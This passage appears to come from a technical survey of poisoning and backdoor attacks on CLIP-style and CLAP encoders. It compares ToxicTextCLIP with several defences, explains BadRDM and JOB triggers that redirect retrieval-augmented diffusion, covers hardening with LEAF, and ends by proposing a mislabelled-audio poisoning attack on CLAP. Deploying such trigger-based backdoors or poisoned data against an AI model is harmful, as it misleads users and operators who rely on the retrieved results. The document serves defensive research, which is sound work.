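Yao and colleagues tested ToxicTextCLIP against three defences, but not against Semantic Shield. RoCLIP keeps a pool of text embeddings and trains the model to match each image with the most similar text in the pool instead of its own caption. SafeCLIP first trains the image encoder on images alone and the text encoder on text alone, then sorts pairs into safe and suspicious ones as training continues. CleanCLIP is applied after training and retrains the two encoders separately on clean data, here 100,000 pairs. The results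 below are for CC3M.

| Defence | Photographs given the attacker's subject | "zx": boat first | "zx": boat in top ten | Sentence: boat first | Sentence: boat in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 92.7% | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
| RoCLIP | 70.8% | 48.2% | 97.7% | 91.2% | 99.6% |
| CleanCLIP | 75.0% | 90.7% | 99.4% | 86.6% | 100% |
| SafeCLIP | 64.2% | 29.7% | 67.7% | 61.0% | 82.5% |

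Yao and colleagues describe the attack as bypassing all three defences. That is fair for CleanCLIP, but SafeCLIP reduced the success of the "zx" trigger by about two-thirds. RoCLIP halved the share of first places for "zx" and barely changed the top ten, so it would give little protection to a generator that receives ten images. (The 64.2% for SafeCLIP can't be a share of 24 photographs in a single run, so it is either an average or a misprint.)

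### A corrupted retriever with an untouched generator

An attacker can train an encoder on false pairs and distribute it, rather than rely on someone else to collect those pairs. BadRDM, a 2025 attack, does this to diffusion models that retrieve images. The attacker adds a few pictures to the image database and retrains the retriever with a contrastive loss that treats those pictures as the correct matches for requests containing a trigger. Other requests keep their normal matches, so the retriever still performs well in ordinary use.

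Suppose the planted pictures show cats, and a user's request for a dog on a beach contains the trigger. The corrupted text encoder places the request near the cat pictures, and the system retrieves them. The diffusion model then uses their features, so the image it generates can look like a cat. The attacker hasn't changed the diffusion model, so an operator who inspected only that model would find nothing wrong.

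In many systems, the generator still receives the user's prompt, so a request for a dog can conflict with the retrieved images. *Red-teaming Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models via Poisoning Knowledge Bases* (2026) identifies such conflicts as a weakness of earlier backdoor attacks. It proposes JOB, an attack that doesn't require access to the model's parameters. JOB plants a few pictures of the target subject and learns a trigger to go with them.

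BadRDM is harder to carry out than an attack that only plants entries, because the operator has to install the attacker's encoder as well as accept the attacker's pictures. Operators can avoid installing a malicious encoder by downloading encoders only from their original publishers and checking the files' hashes. That wouldn't help against ToxicTextCLIP, because the original publisher trains the encoder on the poisoned data.

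### Training an encoder to resist small changes

Adversarial fine-tuning further trains a finished encoder on inputs that an attack has altered. At each step, a program looks for the small change that moves an input's embedding furthest, and training then adjusts the encoder to undo that movement.

Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, applied this to CLIP's text encoder. Their method, LEAF, follows an earlier one for image encoders called FARE. It minimises:

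$$\min_{\theta}\sum_{i}\;\max_{S_i'}\;\big\|f_0(S_i)-f_\theta(S_i')\big\|^2$$

Here *S*ᵢ is a sentence, *S*ᵢ′ is a version with at most *k* characters inserted, deleted or replaced, *f*₀ is the original text encoder and *f*_θ is the encoder being trained. The new encoder learns to place the altered sentence where the original encoder placed the unaltered one. Components that rely on CLIP's embeddings can therefore use the new encoder without being retrained.

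Trying every possible change would take too long, so LEAF picks 50 random positions in the sentence, puts a space at each in turn, and keeps the position that moves the embedding furthest. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the one that moves the embedding furthest. This took about 3 seconds for 128 sentences, compared with 15 to 118 seconds for two versions of a more thorough attack. Encoders trained with the faster attack were almost as robust as those trained with the more thorough one.

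Changing a single letter can turn "cat" into "car", and an encoder that learned to treat those words as the same would perform worse. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore excluded changes that created a new English word. Without this rule, image classification accuracy fell much further.

The table shows accuracy for CLIP ViT-L/14 on ImageNet photographs and on AG News, a set of news items sorted by topic. The attacker could change each colour value in an image by at most 2/255, or change one character in a text.

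| Hardened encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, altered | AG News, clean | AG News, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| Image | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| Text | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| Both | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

Hardening one encoder did almost nothing for the other medium. Hardening both cost 3.8 percentage points of clean accuracy on ImageNet.

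Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested image search by altering the wording of MSCOCO captions to bring their embeddings closer to that of an unrelated text, then using the altered captions as queries. The table gives the percentage of searches in which the correct image ranked first, for the ordinary encoders and for versions with both encoders hardened against attack.

| Encoder | Clean: ordinary, hardened | One character changed: ordinary, hardened | Two characters changed: ordinary, hardened |
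|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 49.1, 48.7 | 37.3, 45.1 | 30.7, 40.2 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 58.6, 56.8 | 47.8, 53.0 | 39.3, 49.3 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14 | 60.6, 56.0 | 47.9, 52.3 | 37.5, 48.7 |

Hardening recovered about half or more of the accuracy lost when two characters were changed. It lowered accuracy on clean searches by 0.4 to 4.7 points, with the largest drop for ViT-g/14.

The hardened text encoders also improved image generation in SDXL, a diffusion model that reads its prompt with two CLIP text encoders. When an attacker misspelled the prompt to move its embedding away from the original, SDXL's pictures matched the intended caption better with the hardened encoders than with its own. In five examples with two characters changed, SDXL drew something completely different for two of the captions with its own encoders, but roughly the right scene for all five with the hardened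 ones.

In the search and generation tests, the attacker altered the request, not an entry in the database. The image encoder results are more relevant to altered images, but they cover changes of up to 2/255, an eighth of the 16/255 limit that Zhang, Suya and colleagues used for their hubs. An encoder that resists the smaller change may still fail against the larger one.

### Why a fluent caption can survive hardening

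The attacker writes a planted music caption from scratch instead of slightly altering a harmless one. Its embedding already lies near the request, so there is no change for the encoder to resist.

LEAF would even tend to keep the caption where it is, because its loss rewards the new encoder for agreeing with the old one. Let *q* and *c* be the old embeddings of a request and a caption, and *q*′ and *c*′ the new ones, all of length 1. Then:

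$$|q'\cdot c'-q\cdot c|\le\|q'-q\|+\|c'-c\|$$

If fine-tuning moves each embedding by at most 0.05, the cosine similarity between any two can change by at most 0.1. A caption that scored 0.8 against a request for sleep music would still score at least 0.7, while a genuine caption's score could rise by at most 0.1.

Hardening an encoder against whole-word changes could make it easier to fool. Cheng and Lerch found that music-text encoders already respond very little when two instruments swap properties, and an encoder trained to ignore more such changes would be easier to mislead with a fluent caption. Abad Rocamora and colleagues left word-level attacks out of their tests because those attacks often change a sentence's meaning. They also say they haven't tested LEAF on retrieval-augmented generation.

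More suitable training would teach the encoder to separate texts that share most of their words but differ in meaning. NegCLIP, which was trained to distinguish word order, was fooled by fewer of the captions that Ahn and colleagues had chosen to fool CLIP, although about a quarter still succeeded. For music, the training data would need pairs of captions that sound alike but serve opposite purposes, and people would have to judge which purpose each piece suits.

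Hardening may also help an attacker who starts from a point in the space and searches for text whose embedding is close to it. Abad Rocamora and colleagues gave a search program the embeddings of 100 captions and had it reconstruct the text. With the ordinary ViT-L/14, the program recovered 34.4% of the words, and the embeddings of its reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the targets. With the hardened version, those figures rose to 46.4% and 0.95. They present this as a gain in interpretability, but finding a hub text involves the same kind of search. The targets were embeddings of real captions, and a centroid might be harder to reach.

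### Training against hubs

The methods the previous section described for reducing hubs correct the scores after training. In *NeighborRetr*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead try to prevent hubs from forming while they train a search model that starts from CLIP.

They distinguish items that appear in many results because they are relevant from items that appear without being relevant. To tell them apart, the program calculates each item's centrality, which is its average similarity to a large stored sample from the other medium, and subtracts it from the item's similarity to the query:

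$$\tilde S(x,y)=S(x,y)-\hat C(y)$$

Suppose a hub has a similarity of 0.40 to a query and a centrality of 0.35, while a relevant video has a similarity of 0.33 and a centrality of 0.10. The hub ranks higher on similarity alone, but subtracting centrality gives the hub 0.05 and the video 0.23. Training uses these corrected scores to choose which neighbours to bring closer to the query. Another loss term encourages the model to retrieve all items about equally often, which helps antihubs, the items that would otherwise never appear.

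Compared with training the same model on a plain contrastive loss, this reduced the skewness of the *k*-occurrences on MSR-VTT from 5.97 to 3.20 and the share of antihubs from 63% to 23%. Search accuracy also improved slightly. The correct video ranked first for 49.5% of captions, against 49.0% for the best earlier method in the comparison. The benefit also held on a different video collection, where querybank normalisation worked poorly because its bank came from the original training data.

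Lin and colleagues measured natural hubs. An attacker makes an adversarial hub after training, by optimising an image against the finished encoder, so training could not have pushed that image away. The requests still have a centroid in the new space, and the attacker can aim at it.

Training could weaken such a hub by spreading the queries further apart. In ImageBind, texts had an average cosine of 0.219 with one another, so an image at their centroid could have an average cosine of about 0.47 with them. If training lowered the average between texts to 0.10, the centroid image could average only about 0.32, barely above the 0.311 of a correct image. It is unclear whether NeighborRetr spreads queries this way, because the reported measures count how often items appear in the results, not how similar the queries are.

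### What happens when training narrows the modality gap?

Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, found that closing the modality gap can create a new problem in CLIP, although closing it might seem to be a defence against altered images because the gap keeps the scores of correct matches low.

They studied classification, where CLIP compares an image with a short text for each possible class and picks the closest. The simplest way to narrow the gap is to move all images towards the texts and all texts towards the images. If *g* is the average image embedding minus the average text embedding, and α sets the strength of the correction, the new score for image *x* and class text *t* is:

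$$(x-\alpha g)\cdot(t+\alpha g)=x\cdot t+\alpha\,x\cdot g-\alpha\,g\cdot t-\alpha^2\|g\|^2$$

For a given image, the only terms on the right that differ between classes are the original score *x* · *t* and −α*g* · *t*. The second term doesn't depend on the image, so it gives some classes a larger bonus than others for every image. If the correct class leads a rival by 0.03 on the original score but the rival's bonus is 0.05 larger, CLIP picks the rival, even though the image and text embeddings are closer together than before.

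Across ten sets of images, accuracy rose with a mild correction but fell with a strong one, as CLIP assigned more and more images to a few classes. At α = 0.5, the rank correlation between a class's bonus and the number of images assigned to that class averaged 0.74.

Methods that narrow the gap through training generally did better, and kept or improved accuracy. For one of them, CLIPRefine, accuracy still tended to be lower when predictions were more concentrated. Sato and colleagues call this evidence correlational and say they explain the cause only for the simple shift.

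They didn't test retrieval, but the same algebra applies to a typed request and a database of images. The term that differs between entries is then α*x* · *g*, which adds more to the scores of images far from the texts, whatever the request, so those images could become hubs. It would add less to the score of an altered image moved towards the texts, which might lower that image's rank. An attacker who knew about the correction could include it when calculating the perturbation. The algebra ignores the final scaling to length 1, so a test on real searches could give different results.

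A music system that compares requests with captions is comparing text with text, so narrowing the gap between modalities wouldn't address the weakness that planted captions exploit.

### How CLAP's training could be attacked

CLAP is trained with the same loss as CLIP but on much less data, so an attacker would need fewer false pairs to make up a given share of the training set. The 840 pairs in the ToxicTextCLIP test would be about 0.13% of the 633,526 audio-text pairs that Wu and colleagues gathered from public sources, a slightly larger share than in the successful test on CC3M.

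Poisoned training data could also redirect a music system whose knowledge base contains no planted captions. CLAP's training moves the embeddings of two captions closer together when the captions are paired with similar sounds. If an attacker uploaded many horror drones labelled as music for sleep, and a developer trained on them, the embeddings of sleep requests and of genuine horror captions would both move towards the embeddings of those sounds. The system might then respond to a sleep request by retrieving genuine MusicCaps entries that accurately describe ominous drones, and checks on the knowledge base would find nothing to remove.

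This is a prediction based on how contrastive training works. Researchers could test it by training two copies of CLAP, one with the mislabelled drones and one without, and comparing the captions each retrieves for the same requests.
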